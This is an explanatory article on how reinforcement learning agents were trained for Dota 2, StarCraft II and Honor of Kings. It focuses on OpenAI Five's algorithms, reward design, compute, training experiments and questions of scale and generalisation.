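# Reinforcement learning in Dota 2, StarCraft II and Honor of Kings, and how far it generalises

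## What makes these three games hard for a learning agent?

Dota 2, StarCraft II and Honor of Kings are competitive video games in which both sides act at the same time and each sees only part of the map. Between 2018 and 2020, three companies trained agents (programs that choose their own actions) that could beat leading human players. OpenAI built OpenAI Five for Dota 2, DeepMind built AlphaStar for StarCraft II, and Tencent built several agents for Honor of Kings, its own mobile game. The strongest agent in each case learned much of its skill through reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it.

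In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined reinforcement learning with a search through possible future moves, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. But Go players can see the whole board and have time to think between moves. In Dota 2, StarCraft II and Honor of Kings, players see only part of the map and must act in real time.

### The games

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, for the whole match. Streams of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, walk towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. Players kill creeps and other units for gold, which they spend on items that strengthen their heroes. The match ends when one team destroys the ancient, a large structure in the other team's base. Before play begins, the teams pick their heroes in a stage called the draft,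 and the ten chosen heroes form the lineup. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports 117 heroes in the normal game, of which OpenAI Five supported 17.

Honor of Kings is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) like Dota 2, and a Dota 2 player would recognise most of it. *Hierarchical Macro Strategy Model for MOBA Game AI* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2018) describes a map with three lanes and four jungle areas. Each team has three defensive turrets in each lane, and players hunt creatures in the jungle for gold and experience. Every hero starts at level 1 with very little gold. A team wins by breaking through the turrets and destroying the enemy base. The player steers with an on-screen joystick and uses the hero's skills by pressing buttons. The main screen shows the hero's surroundings in detail, and a small map in the corner shows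 the rest in outline. *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) divides the player's task into "where to go" on the map and "what to do" on arrival. Players call these macro-strategy and micromanagement, and a strong player needs both.

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game, usually played one against one. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings and call for different strategies. A player controls a whole base and army rather than a single hero, starting with a small base and a few workers and using them to gather resources, construct buildings, research technology and raise an army. Later in the game, a player may direct hundreds of units while still running the economy. A player who loses every building loses the game. A typical game lasts about ten minutes and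 involves thousands of actions, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues.

The table compares the games in the form the agents played them. The observation sizes for Honor of Kings come from *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Tencent's paper on an agent that could play forty heroes. The other figures come from the papers already named.

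| | Dota 2 | StarCraft II | Honor of Kings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Five against five, one hero each | One against one, up to hundreds of units each | Five against five, one hero each |
| Typical length | About 45 minutes | About 10 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| What the agent observes at each step | About 16,000 values | Up to 512 units with their attributes, and map layers on a 128 × 128 grid | 9,227 numbers and six map layers of 17 × 17 |
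| What the game hides | Everything away from the team's own units and buildings | Enemy units that no friendly unit sees; most details of enemy units outside the camera view | Enemy units beyond a certain distance from the team's own units |

### Where the difficulty comes from

The first difficulty is the length of a match. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, so a 45-minute match required about 20,000 decisions. Berner and colleagues compare this with roughly 150 moves in Go and 80 in chess. Published step counts are easy to misread because some are counts of frames and others of decisions. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists about 81,000 steps for Dota 2, which is the number of frames. The 20,000 that Wu and colleagues give for Honor of Kings is also a frame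 count. The research version of the game released with *Honor of Kings Arena* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defaults to one action every 133 milliseconds, which would mean about 9,000 decisions in twenty minutes.

Each decision also involves more information than in a board game, though the difference is smaller than some published comparisons imply. Berner and colleagues estimate that a Go program reads about 6,000 yes-or-no values per position, while OpenAI Five read 16,000 values, most of them continuous quantities such as health and distance. Wu and colleagues report a much larger gap, with 10^170 possible positions in Go and 10^20,000 possible states in Honor of Kings. Later papers repeat the second figure, but it does not follow from the quantities listed beside it: ten heroes, some 2,000 positions and about ten conditions for each. If each hero occupies one position in one condition,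 these multiply out to roughly 10^43 states. Creeps, turrets and cooldown timers would add a great deal to that total. The number of available actions is also very large and differs from hero to hero.

All three games also hide the map under a "fog of war" that lifts only around a side's own forces. When an enemy hero drops out of sight in Dota 2, it may be collecting gold in a far corner or waiting in ambush nearby, and good play depends on guessing which. StarCraft II also limits human players to a camera view of part of the battlefield, and DeepMind gave AlphaStar a similar camera. The agent received little information about enemy units outside that view except their owner and position.

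Rewards are sparse because the main one, for winning, comes only at the end of a game, after thousands of actions, with no signal showing which of them led to the win. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In a team game, credit must also be divided among players, since five heroes share one result and a hero who played badly may still finish on the winning side. DeepMind's basic reward for AlphaStar was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. OpenAI and Tencent also gave smaller rewards during the game for events such as gaining gold, a practice known as reward shaping.

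The variety of heroes further complicates the two MOBA games. A healer, an archer and an assassin have different skills, so the same button does something different for each. Wei and colleagues write that controlling a different hero "is like playing a different game". This is why the size of the hero pool matters so much when comparing OpenAI's results with Tencent's.

### How reinforcement learning works

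At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is often zero. The aim is to maximise the total reward still to come, which researchers call the return:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards more. Berner and colleagues convert the discount factor into a planning horizon with the formula H = T / (1 − γ), where T is the game time that one step takes. With steps of 0.133 seconds and γ = 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes.

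Small differences in γ have large effects over a game this long. At γ = 0.9993, a reward 20,000 steps away keeps less than a millionth of its value, so at the start of a match, winning would add almost nothing to the return. OpenAI tested the effect by continuing to train an already skilled agent with different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the version it started from, up to the longest tested (six to twelve minutes), although the gains tapered off. DeepMind did not discount AlphaStar's reward for winning. Tencent used γ = 0.998, which at 133 milliseconds per step gives a horizon of just over a minute.

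The policy, written π(a | s), is the function that turns what the agent has observed into a probability for each action. In all three systems it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. In a game with hidden information, s stands for the history of the agent's observations so far, not the true state of the map.

Alongside the policy, each group trained a value function V(s), which estimates the return to expect from the present situation. Its purpose is to judge actions long before the match ends. Suppose the only reward is 1 for a win, so that V is simply the estimated chance of winning. Before a hero attacks a turret the estimate stands at 60 per cent, and just after the attack it stands at 65. The attack turned out 5 points better than expected. This difference is the advantage of the action, and in its simplest form the calculation is:

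A = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

An action has a positive advantage if it did better than the agent's usual play from that position, and a negative advantage if it did worse. A strong move in a lost game can therefore still have a positive advantage, which a win-or-loss signal alone would not allow. However, the advantage estimate is only as accurate as the value function, which is poor early in training.

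Policy-gradient methods use the advantage to change the policy. For each action the agent took, the training program works out which small change in the network's parameters would make that action more probable. It then multiplies that change by the advantage. Good actions become more likely and bad ones less so, in proportion to how good or bad they were. In symbols, the policy moves in the direction

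E[ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

where E means an average over many decisions and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that raises the probability of action a. Any single advantage contains a good deal of luck, such as an opponent's blunder a second later. Averaging over very large numbers of decisions removes most of it.

A practical problem arises because play and learning run in parallel on separate machines. By the time a stretch of play reaches the learning program, the policy has already changed, so the data describe the choices of a slightly older policy. Such experience is known as off-policy data. The standard tool for dealing with it is the probability ratio:

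ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

If the old policy chose an attack with probability 10 per cent and the updated policy would choose it with probability 12 per cent, the ratio is 1.2. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that OpenAI used and that Tencent modified, puts a limit on this ratio:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The "clip" function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Both companies set ε to 0.2. In the example, raising the probability of a good attack from 10 to 12 per cent improves the objective, but raising it further brings no more gain. Likewise, lowering the probability of a bad action from 10 per cent improves the objective only until it reaches 8 per cent. This limit keeps one batch of lucky or outdated games from drastically changing a policy that took months to train. It applies separately to each round of updates, so the policy can still change a lot over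 many rounds.

The last component is memory, because a policy that used only the current observation would have no record of an enemy hero who walked into the fog two seconds ago. All three groups therefore built a long short-term memory (LSTM) into their networks. An LSTM is a layer that passes a list of numbers from one step to the next. At every step, learned gates set how much of the old content to keep, how much of the new observation to add, and how much to pass on to the rest of the network.

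### Opponents, cycles and equilibrium

In Dota 2, StarCraft II and Honor of Kings, the agent faces an opponent, so its best action depends on what somebody else will do. All three are zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Unlike chess and Go, they are also games of imperfect information, meaning that a player cannot see everything that matters.

All three groups trained their agents largely by self-play, against current or past copies of the agent itself. This supplies unlimited practice against an opponent of about the right strength. But an agent that learns only to beat its latest strategy can go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where it would switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

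An agent that trains only against its latest version can go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the agent makes no overall progress. Game theorists call strategies that beat one another in a circle non-transitive. StarCraft II has a similar circle, which can be simplified to three openings. An early attack can kill a player who has spent everything on the economy, an economy-first player outgrows one who has invested in early defences, and early defences stop the early attack. The fog of war hides each player's choice until it may be too late to respond, so players may have to commit to an opening without knowing their opponent's, as in rock-paper-scissors.

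Vinyals and colleagues counted such circles among the agents they had trained, looking for sets of three in which each agent beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time. Across all agents of all three races, they found about 3 million circles that included at least one exploiter, an agent trained to beat particular other agents rather than to be strong in general. They found only about 200 among the main agents, which were meant to play well against anybody. Many such circles are therefore possible in StarCraft II, but the larger count doesn't measure how common they are among human players, because DeepMind trained three exploiters for every main agent and narrow specialists tend to produce circles.

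Four terms describe what a learner should aim for instead. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. For example, paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays rock. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option at random a third of the time. A strategy that randomises like this is called a mixed strategy. Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses against its best response, compared with equilibrium play. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the best response is to always play paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, averaging +0.25 per round. Equilibrium play averages zero, so this player's exploitability is 0.25. For a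 player who always chooses rock, it is 1.

One classical remedy for circling is fictitious self-play, in which the agent learns a best response to the average of all its past versions, not just the latest. Vinyals and colleagues note that in two-player zero-sum games the resulting mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. That result assumes exact best responses, which no one can compute for StarCraft II, and AlphaStar's training method differs from fictitious self-play in several ways.

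An agent could beat nearly everyone it meets and still be highly exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper against people who favour rock wins far more often than the equilibrium mixture does, but it loses every game to an opponent who notices and plays scissors. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in games as large as these three. Researchers can train a new opponent against a fixed agent and measure how often it wins, but that gives only a lower bound, since a better opponent might win more often.

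### What the ratings measure

Research on these games uses three rating systems. In each, the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Elo, the oldest, comes from chess. On the usual chess scale, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 per cent. DeepMind and Tencent used Elo to compare versions of their agents.

OpenAI measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. On the scale Berner and colleagues used, random play is set at 0, and a player rated about 8.3 points above an opponent wins 80 per cent of their games. A hand-written program that could beat beginners but not amateurs had a rating of about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions had a rating of 254.

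StarCraft II's online system uses a Match Making Rating (MMR) to pair players of similar strength. Under the formula that Blizzard, the game's developer, supplied to DeepMind, a 100-point lead predicts a win rate of about 57 per cent, and a 568-point lead predicts 84 per cent. The three scales are not interchangeable, nor are two Elo scales built from different pools of players.

All such ratings give each player a single number, so they cannot represent a circle in which each player beats the next. If rock, paper and scissors were three players in a tournament, they would finish with equal ratings, and the system would predict an even contest between rock and paper, even though paper would win every time. A rating also summarises results against the pool of opponents who produced it, and an unusual opponent from outside that pool can do much better against the player than the rating implies.

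### Kinds of generalisation

An agent generalises when it performs well in conditions that differ from those of its training. The claim means little until somebody specifies which conditions. Wei and colleagues make one such distinction for Honor of Kings. They separate facing a new enemy hero, where the agent's own controls stay the same, from controlling a new hero, where the controls themselves change. With twenty heroes on each side, their research version of the game yields 400 different tasks. Work on the three games raises a wider range of cases:

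- New opponents. The rules and heroes are familiar, but a person or program plays in a way that the agent never met in self-play.
- New teammates. An agent that trained beside copies of itself has to cooperate with people, or with agents from another training run.
- New heroes, maps or rules. The game is still recognisably the same, but the publisher has changed part of it, or the players have chosen something that training left out.
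- Other problems. Researchers take the training method to a different task, such as controlling a robot, and train a new agent there.
- Other games. A single model plays a game that it did not train on, or plays many games at once.

In the first three cases, the trained network carries over. In the fourth, usually only the training method does, so success is evidence about the algorithm but doesn't show whether a Dota 2 agent understands anything beyond Dota 2. It also matters whether the agent trains further under the new conditions. Playing a new hero well at the first attempt is a stronger result than adapting to that hero after another week of self-play, which shows that the network's existing skills are a useful starting point.

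## How did OpenAI Five learn Dota 2 by playing itself?

OpenAI Five started with random parameters and trained for ten months, from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, by playing Dota 2 against itself. It did not imitate recordings of human matches. The team used human data only to vary the items that heroes carried in training, drawing on statistics of what people usually buy. OpenAI (2018) reports that in a slightly earlier version, heroes at first walked aimlessly around the map. Within hours they were collecting gold and fighting over the middle of the map, and within days they were using basic human tactics, such as moving between lanes to gain an advantage.

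The policy and the value function shared one network of about 159 million parameters, 84 per cent of them in an LSTM layer with 4,096 units. Five copies of this network, with the same parameters, each played one hero on a team. Each copy had its own memory and an extra input that identified its hero.

### The training loop

The system split the work among several pools of machines, as Berner and colleagues describe:

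1. Game workers, which used ordinary processors (CPUs), ran the matches at about half normal speed. At that speed they could run slightly more than twice as many matches at once. At each decision, a worker sent the heroes' observations to a pool of graphics processors (GPUs).
2. These GPUs ran the policy on about 60 observations at a time, picked an action for each at random according to the policy's probabilities, and returned the actions to the workers.
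3. After 256 decisions, or about 34 seconds of game time, the worker sent that stretch of play to the optimisers, without waiting for the match to end.
4. Each optimiser, another GPU, kept recent play in a buffer. It drew 120 samples of 16 consecutive decisions and calculated how to change the parameters. The system averaged these changes across all the optimisers and applied the average to every copy of the network.
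5. After 32 such updates, the optimisers published a new version of the parameters to a central store. The GPUs running the policy checked the store frequently and loaded the newest version, often in the middle of a match.

At its largest, the system had 1,536 optimisers, so each update used about 2.9 million time steps (120 × 16 × 1,536), each with decisions for five heroes. Up to 1,440 more GPUs ran the policy, and up to 172,800 CPUs ran the game.

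By the time OpenAI Five played the world champions, its optimisers had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. (One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a whole day.) This figure excludes running the policy and running the game, each of which accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the total cost, as did the optimisers.

### Choosing past opponents

The latest version of OpenAI Five played itself in 80 per cent of training matches and an older version in the other 20 per cent. Playing older versions was meant to prevent what the team called strategy collapse, in which an agent forgets how to play against any opponent but its immediate predecessor.

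Every ten versions, the program added the current one to a pool of N past opponents. Each opponent i had a quality score qᵢ, and the program chose it with probability

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ)

A newcomer started with the highest score in the pool. If a past opponent won its match, its score stayed the same. If it lost, its score fell:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N pᵢ), with η = 0.01

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for the program picking some opponents more often than others. An opponent half as likely to be picked loses twice as many points per defeat. Each opponent's expected loss per match is therefore η/N multiplied by the current agent's chance of beating it, so the easiest opponents' scores fall fastest. Early in training, when the agent was improving quickly, old versions soon dropped out of use. Later, many more stayed in use. The scheme resembles fictitious self-play, but the agent mostly played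 its latest version rather than an average of all versions.

### What the optimisers maximised

OpenAI trained the network with PPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give its full objective as an average over many decisions:

E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − c₁(V − V_target)² + c₂S ]

The first term is the clipped objective from the previous section, where ρ is the probability ratio, A is the advantage and ε is 0.2. The "min" matters when an update has changed an action's probability in the wrong direction. Suppose a good action has become less likely as a side effect of other changes, and its ratio has fallen to 0.7. Clipping alone would fix the value at 0.8A, so this term would not push the action's probability back up. Taking the minimum gives 0.7A instead, which rises as the action becomes more likely.

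Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82. With no limit on policy changes, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy far worse than a random one.

The second term trains the value function by penalising the squared gap between its estimate, V, and a target calculated from play. The third term keeps the agent trying alternatives by rewarding entropy, S, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. OpenAI lowered c₂, the weight on entropy, from 0.01 to 0.001 during training. In small-scale tests of early training, 0.01 worked best. A weight of zero slowed learning but didn't stop it, and higher weights made play too random.

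To calculate the advantage, OpenAI used a method called generalised advantage estimation. It starts from the one-step comparison in the previous section, here called δ, and adds the same comparison for later steps with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

OpenAI set λ to 0.95, so the weight falls to about a third after 20 decisions, or 2.7 seconds of play. Anything that happens much later affects the advantage almost entirely through the value function. A hero's first step in a three-minute plan therefore gets credit only if the value function already assigns a high value to the resulting position.

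### The reward

The team chose the rewards once, at the start of the project, from its own knowledge of the game, and changed them little afterwards. Some of the weights were:

| Event | Reward | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | All five heroes |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | All five heroes |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | All five heroes |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero that gained it |
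| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | The hero that gained them |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that made the kill |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that died |

The negative reward for a kill only partly offsets the reward for the large amount of gold and experience that the kill brings.

OpenAI then adjusted the rewards in three ways. First, it multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. Heroes earn far more late in a match than early on, so unadjusted rewards would have concentrated learning on the endgame. With the adjustment, a gain of 1,000 gold was worth 6 points at the start and about 1.3 after half an hour.

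The second adjustment made the rewards zero-sum by subtracting the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own. If a hero earned 3 points while its enemies averaged 1, it received 2. OpenAI explains that without this adjustment, the agents might have found situations that rewarded both teams. For example, the two teams could have collected gold peacefully in separate parts of the map.

The third adjustment, which OpenAI called team spirit, set how far heroes shared their rewards:

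rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is hero i's own reward (not the probability ratio in PPO), ρ̄ is the team average and τ is the team spirit, between 0 and 1. Suppose one hero gains 500 gold, worth 3 points, and its four teammates gain nothing, so the team average is 0.6. At τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 2.28 points and each teammate receives 0.18. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.6.

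Sharing rewards fully among the five heroes matches the real aim, since the team wins or loses together, but it makes learning noisy because each hero's reward depends heavily on what four teammates did. OpenAI raised τ, the degree of sharing, from 0.3 to 1 over the run. In small-scale tests, agents with τ = 0 learned fastest at the very beginning, but agents with τ = 0.5 had overtaken them by TrueSkill 150.

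An agent trained on rewards like these may not learn the policy that wins most often. Some kinds of shaped reward are proven to leave the best policy unchanged, but Berner and colleagues note that the proof does not cover theirs. While investigating a fault, a team member set 128 of the network's parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55 per cent of its matches against the original. It earned almost the same shaped reward, however, which the team thought was why training had never found the improvement.

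OpenAI also tested whether the agent could learn from winning and losing alone, in a small-scale run with a horizon of one hour instead of three minutes because the reward might come that much later. The agent reached TrueSkill 155, well above the hand-written bot's rating of roughly 105, but needed much more practice than one trained with shaped rewards. It played the opening poorly but learned to coordinate fights near the end of a match, closer to the reward. In an earlier experiment with one hero per side, an agent trained on wins alone learned about ten times more slowly but still reached semi-professional level. Shaped rewards were therefore not essential for competent play. The version that beat the champions was rated about 100 points above 155, so it is unknown whether an agent could have reached that level without shaped rewards.

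### How far ahead the agent looked

The horizon formula in the previous section gives OpenAI Five a planning horizon of 67 seconds at γ = 0.998 and 444 seconds at γ = 0.9997. OpenAI's 2018 account describes the same settings by their half-lives, the time it takes for a future reward to lose half its value, which are 46 seconds and about five minutes. These figures agree with the horizons, because a half-life is about 0.69 times the horizon. The longest half-life in the original PPO experiments was half a second. Over the full run, OpenAI Five's horizon grew from 60 seconds to 840 seconds (14 minutes).

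In the experiment that showed win-rate gains from longer horizons, described in the previous section, one copy of the agent kept training at its original horizon of 180 seconds as a control. Extra practice alone therefore cannot explain why the longer horizons did better. The experiment provides no evidence about agents early in training, which the team did not expect to plan so far ahead.

Longer horizons also require more data. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated this effect with a toy task in which a network labels handwritten digits and gets an immediate reward for each correct answer. They varied how many later rewards the algorithm credited to each answer. Because an answer has no effect on the next digit, the later rewards added only noise. The number of attempts needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy rose roughly linearly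 with the horizon, except at very short horizons. In Dota 2, an early action can affect a later reward, so a longer horizon adds useful information as well as noise.

### Batch size, stale data and reuse

Berner and colleagues also tested how the amount and freshness of the data affected learning. These runs covered about the first week of training and used 64 optimisers. Their normal batch was 122,880 time steps, an eighth of the smallest batch used to train OpenAI Five. The team compared how many parameter versions each run and a baseline run needed to reach a given TrueSkill rating. Four identical baseline runs differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, but the team lacked the resources to repeat every variant.

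When the team increased the batch size, it enlarged every pool of machines together so that the larger batches contained new matches rather than repeats. A run with eight times the baseline batch size reached TrueSkill 175 about 2.5 times as fast as the baseline. This saved time but not computation, because the run needed about 3.2 times as much data to reach the same skill.

Large batches help by averaging out the noise in individual decisions. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, express this as a gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is

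B = tr(Σ) / |G|²

G is the true gradient, the direction that would improve the policy without noise, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradient estimates from single examples. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per update when the batch is much smaller than B, but adds almost no progress when it is much larger. McCandlish and colleagues estimated B at 10 million or more for five-a-side Dota 2, compared with tens of thousands during much of an image classifier's training.

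Dota 2 training sped up less with larger batches than this suggests it should have. The speedup should have been almost proportional to batch size across the range Berner and colleagues tested. One likely reason for the shortfall is that the noise scale grows as an agent improves, and their runs covered only early training. The larger batches did help more at higher skill levels. The team also used the same learning rate for every batch size, which may have limited the gains from larger batches.

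The second experiment measured the effect of stale data. Early in the project, workers sent their data only when a match ended, by which time the policy had gone through thousands of updates. Berner and colleagues write that the resulting gradients were "often useless or destructive". For the experiment, they held finished stretches of play in a queue before sending them to the optimisers. A delay of about eight versions of the policy, only a few minutes, slowed learning significantly. The final system kept the delay to one version or less.

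Machines stand idle when they have to wait for perfectly fresh data. In one comparison, a run that used only fresh data learned about as much per update as the normal system, but took nearly three times as long to reach TrueSkill 150.

The third experiment varied how often the optimisers used each sample. The team did this by cutting the number of game workers to a half, a quarter and an eighth while keeping the optimisers the same. Using each sample two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning. With an eighth of the workers, the optimisers used each sample about six times, and the agent stalled below TrueSkill 75, worse than the hand-written bot. Fewer workers also meant less varied matches, which may partly explain the poorer results. Still, the result is striking because Schulman and colleagues designed PPO to make several passes over the same data.

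Because the algorithm learns so little from each sample, it needs a vast number of new ones. By OpenAI's count, OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota 2, averaging 250 years per day of training. For the one-against-one game, Hilton and colleagues roughly estimated that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to match what a very large network would learn from 5 billion steps, which makes people 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. Part of that advantage comes from what people know before they first play.

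### Changing the network without starting again

Dota 2 changed several times during the project as new items and abilities appeared, and OpenAI changed its code to give the agent new observations and more actions. Many of these changes altered the shape of the network. Retraining from scratch each time would have taken months, so the team developed techniques it called "surgery" to alter the network while preserving its skill.

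The simplest case is widening a layer. Suppose a network calculates

y = W₁x + B₁, then z = W₂y + B₂

Suppose y contains two values, 3 and 5, and the next layer calculates z = 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. Surgery adds a third value to y. The new entries in W₁ and B₁ are random, so the third value might be 7. The new entry in W₂ is zero, so z = 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 + 0 × 7, which is still 11. The wider network plays exactly as before, and training can then change the zero if the new value is useful. The entries in W₁ and B₁ are random because several new units that started identical would receive identical updates and never learn different things.

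The team also gave new observations zero weights at first. The LSTM was harder to widen because its output feeds back into itself, so no choice of zero weights could both isolate the new units and let them learn. When the team doubled the LSTM in August 2018, taking the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters, it gave the new connections small random weights, as large as possible without noticeably reducing the agent's skill.

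The team had to introduce changes to the game gradually. "Buyback" lets a dead hero return immediately in exchange for gold, and a hand-written rule initially decided when to use it. When the team gave the network control of buyback all at once, the network used it badly, and the agent began adapting its whole strategy to matches full of such mistakes. The team then enabled such features in only a few training matches at first and slowly raised the share to 100 per cent, going back if the agent's skill fell.

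The team completed over twenty surgeries. One change of game version came just eight days before the match against the world champions, which would have been impossible if every change had required restarting training. The surgery methods could add parts to the network but usually could not remove them, so obsolete inputs stayed in place with fixed values.

### Rerun

After retiring OpenAI Five, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from random parameters, using the final version of the game, code and network from the start.

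| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10 months, with 180 days of training | 2 months |
| Optimisation compute | 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days when it played the champions | 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days |
| Optimiser GPUs | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |
| Time steps per batch | 1.0 to 3.1 million | 1.0 million |
| Horizon | 60 seconds, rising to 840 | 180 seconds, rising to 360 |
| Team spirit | 0.3, rising to 1 | 0.3, rising to 0.8 |

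Rerun used about a fifth of OpenAI Five's computation and won over 98 per cent of its matches against the final version. It was still improving when the team stopped training it. Its horizon never exceeded six minutes, so OpenAI Five's 14-minute horizon was not necessary for play at that level.

Berner and colleagues conclude that surgery saved time but left OpenAI Five weaker than an agent trained from scratch. They roughly estimate that restarting after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they add that they would probably have made fewer changes. Rerun needed less training, but it relied on settings, observations and code that the team had worked out during the ten months of the first run.

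Even with that knowledge, the second attempt had a failure that the first had avoided. The Divine Rapier is a powerful item that drops when its owner dies, and either team can pick it up. When agents in the second attempt began using it, their reward and TrueSkill fell. When the team repeated the run without the item, skill kept rising. OpenAI Five had encountered the Rapier only after its team spirit had reached 1. The team suspected, but did not test, that when heroes shared their rewards less, an item that could suddenly change hands made rewards too erratic for the value function to learn. If so, the order in which an agent encounters parts of a game can affect whether it learns.

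### Was scale the main thing?

OpenAI at first expected to need new algorithms, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of an agent sets goals and another carries them out. After its agent beat the world champions, OpenAI wrote that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". Its main evidence was a comparison between two versions of the agent. An earlier version lost at The International, the game's world championship, in August 2018, after training for about 10,000 years of game time. The version that beat the champions in April 2019 used eight times as much computation and won 99.9 per cent of its matches against the earlier one.

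The project does show that long-term strategy in Dota 2 didn't require a hierarchical method. PPO was already public, and its developers had tested it on far shorter problems. But computation wasn't the only thing that changed between August and April. The team doubled the size of the LSTM four days after the first trophy defeats, added observations and actions, and moved to newer versions of the game. In this comparison, the earlier agent also had to play under conditions closer to those its successor had trained in.

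Rerun is stronger evidence that scale alone does not explain OpenAI Five's success. It beat OpenAI Five with a fifth of the computation, so the final code, settings and uninterrupted training together helped at least as much as a fivefold increase in scale. The data experiments support the same conclusion. Learning slowed sharply when samples were a few minutes too old or the optimisers used them several times, even though the optimisers did just as much work. The system also relied on shaped rewards, randomised training conditions and hand-written rules for some decisions. OpenAI's 2018 statement was more careful, crediting existing algorithms "at sufficient scale and with a reasonable way of exploring".

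The team considered other methods early on, including Q-learning and evolutionary strategies, and chose PPO because it was the first to make progress. No one trained another algorithm at the same scale, so the team did not establish that PPO was the best choice. A different algorithm might have needed far less practice.

Later research has measured the effect of scale more directly. Hilton and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on one-against-one Dota 2 and other tasks, and found that performance approximately followed a formula:

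I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

N is the number of parameters and E is the number of steps of experience. I is the smallest amount of computation that could have produced an equally good agent, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each task. The two terms on the right limit performance separately, so a bigger network helps little without enough experience, and vice versa. For Dota 2, a version of the formula based on TrueSkill also fitted well at lower ratings but fitted poorly at higher ones. Hilton and colleagues suspect that their family of networks could not improve beyond a certain level.

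In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues tested whether small runs could predict large ones. They used a simple algorithm related to PPO on two single-player games, Starpilot and Craftax. Formulas fitted to small runs predicted good batch sizes and network sizes for runs with ten times the computation. With a hundred times the computation, the final agents' win rate was about 11 percentage points lower than predicted. The largest Craftax run still scored 54.0 per cent of the maximum without a new algorithm, against a previous best of 20.6 per cent. However, it used 135 billion frames of experience, compared with 4 billion for the earlier record.

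These results support OpenAI's view that simple methods can achieve a lot with more computation, but they also show that the gains can be uneven. Over one range of computing budgets in Craftax, a smaller network overtook a larger one before falling behind again. Zheng and colleagues think this happened as the agents stopped fighting enemies and learned to enter a dungeon instead, a switch that did not need a larger network. They doubt that one scaling law holds for every game. Their largest run used several thousand times less computation than OpenAI Five, so it cannot show how predictable training would be at the scale of Dota 2.

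## Why did AlphaStar need human replays and a league of opponents?

OpenAI Five began with random play and trained mostly against the latest version of itself. By contrast, each agent in DeepMind's AlphaStar first imitated human players, then improved through reinforcement learning in a league, where some agents existed only to find weaknesses in others. Vinyals and colleagues designed the system this way to deal with exploration and strategic cycles.

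The exploration problem arises because a new strategy usually fails unless the agent carries out every part of it well. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. To switch to air units, it must save resources, construct the right buildings in the right order, train the units and control them skilfully. A clumsy attempt loses more games than the familiar ground army, so training pushes the agent back to what it already does. Random variation over thousands of steps almost never produces the whole sequence.

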